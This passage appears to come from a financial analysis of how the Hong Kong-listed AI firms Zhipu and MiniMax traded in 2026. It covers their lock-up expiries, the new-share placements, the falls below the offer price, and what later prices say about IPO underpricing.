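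| July 17 | 1,107 | +853% | 216 | +31% |
| October 22 | 460.80 | +297% | 160.70 | −2.6% |

#### The July lock-up expiries

The six-month lock-ups ended on July 7 at Zhipu and July 8 at MiniMax. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, reports that 25.68 million Zhipu shares and 150 million MiniMax shares became available for sale. That was about 6% of Zhipu and 48% of MiniMax. At Zhipu, only the cornerstone investors became free to sell.

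At MiniMax, the cornerstone investors held only about 16.5 million of the 150 million shares. The other 133 million or so belonged to earlier investors, who had been unable to sell since the listing. Their shares made up two-thirds of the Class A shares that existed before the IPO, which makes it more likely that MiniMax's free float in January was small.

Stevan Tam, an associate director at Fulbright Financial, told Chan that holders might sell to secure their profits and that new share sales could add to the pressure. Zhipu fell 14.6% on July 6, the day before its lock-up ended, then recovered and closed at HK$1,825 on July 8.

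MiniMax had already lost most of its value by then. Chan values the newly tradable shares at a combined HK$90 billion, which implies a MiniMax price of roughly HK$300, down from HK$840 at the end of May. Investors knew when the lock-up would end, so those who expected a fall had reason to sell beforehand.

#### The July share sales

Both companies sold new shares within days of the expiries. Zhipu announced its sale on July 9, at HK$1,588 a share, 13% below the previous close. It had spent more than 93% of its IPO proceeds by the end of June, although it had planned to spend most of them over three years. Selling new shares usually lowers a stock's price, but Zhipu's rose as much as 9% that morning, to HK$1,989 (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*).

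MiniMax announced its sale of new shares at HK$268 each on July 10 and completed it on July 14. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* also reports that the company issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$335 each, below MiniMax's first-day close of HK$345. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, writes that MiniMax was raising money for its most expensive phase while its share price was falling and shareholders who had just become free to sell were selling.

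| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New shares sold | 19.78 million | 35.6 million |
| Price per share | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Price as a multiple of the IPO price | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| Gross proceeds from shares | HK$31.41 billion | HK$9.54 billion |
| New shares as a portion of the enlarged company | 4.25% | 10.19% |

In January, the two companies sold similar stakes for similar sums. Six months later, Zhipu raised more than three times as much as MiniMax by selling a stake less than half the size.

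Buyers in both sales soon had losses. On July 17, Zhipu fell 28.5% to HK$1,107 and MiniMax 15.6% to HK$216, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), which linked the drop to news about their rival Moonshot. That left Zhipu 30% below its July sale price and MiniMax 19% below.

#### Below the offer price

MiniMax closed at HK$160.70 on October 22, below its offer price. 财新 noted that the company had not released a leading model for a long time and that technology shares were falling worldwide. 凤凰AI研究院's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) adds that Chinese rivals kept releasing cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices abroad. MiniMax had halved the price of its M3 model in June, and the model it released on October 19 did not impress investors.

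Zhipu fell 7.1% the same day, to HK$460.80. 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) reports that MiniMax fell 88% and Zhipu 85% from their peaks to that day's lows. The declines were similar, but Zhipu's peak had been almost 26 times its offer price, compared with eight times for MiniMax.

MiniMax recovered sharply in December. It rose more than 19% on December 3, while Zhipu rose more than 3% (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%！CPO、零售、教育概念板块走弱，科网股跌多涨少*). MiniMax gained another 17% on December 4, after releasing its M4 model (每日经济新闻, 2026, *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%*). Around midday on December 7, it traded at HK$175.20, up more than 12% on the day (伊, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*).

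That price implies closes of about HK$156 on December 4 and about HK$111 on December 2. An investor who paid HK$165 in the IPO was down by about a third on December 2 and up 6% three trading days later.

### What the later prices can test

The amount of money left on the table depends heavily on the comparison date. The table repeats the calculation, in billions of Hong Kong dollars, for the shares each company sold at listing.

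| Price compared with the offer price | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-day close | 0.57 | 5.26 |
| Price of the July share sale | 55.1 | 3.0 |
| Close on October 22 | 12.9 | −0.1 |

On the first day of trading, MiniMax seemed to have lost more money than Zhipu by selling its shares too cheaply. By July, Zhipu seemed to have lost more, and by October MiniMax's shares were trading slightly below their IPO price. These later prices don't show that either company mispriced its IPO, because nobody could have known them in January.

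When MiniMax began trading, investors knew both companies' customers, their revenue for part of 2025, how heavily each offering had been subscribed, and how Zhipu had performed on its first day. They did not know that Zhipu's revenue had nearly tripled in the second half of 2025. They also could not have known that Zhipu would raise the prices of its online models by a total of 83% in early 2026 and still see usage grow by 400%, as 虎嗅网 reports.

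On May 22, both companies were selected for the Hang Seng Tech Index. Bloomberg estimated that this could bring in about HK$51 billion of investment for Zhipu and up to HK$47 billion for MiniMax. Both companies got this boost at the same time, so it can't explain why Zhipu was worth so much more.

MiniMax's consumer and overseas business remains a plausible reason for its larger first-day gain, even though investors later stopped paying extra for it. By the end of May, MiniMax still earned more than 70% of its revenue overseas and had about 300 million users, but its market value was well under half of Zhipu's.

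The two listings only partly fit sentiment theories, which predict that the share with the larger first-day gain will do worse afterwards. MiniMax, which gained more, did do worse than Zhipu. But in March it traded at almost four times its first-day close of HK$345, so if optimism had pushed the price too high in January, it pushed it much higher before fading. Zhipu's offering had also been heavily oversubscribed, yet in October its shares were still worth far more than at their first-day close.

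The lock-up expiries give some support to the view that scarcity had kept prices up. Almost half of MiniMax's shares became tradable, compared with only 6% of Zhipu's, and MiniMax's price did much worse around that time. 证券时报 describes a more extreme case, the design software company Manycore (群核科技). Almost 93% of its shares came out of lock-up on October 19, and its price fell by more than half that month, even though its managers promised the next day not to sell for another year.

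Scarcity does not explain Zhipu's price in early July. The expiry more than doubled the number of Zhipu's IPO shares that could trade, and the price rose over the next two days.
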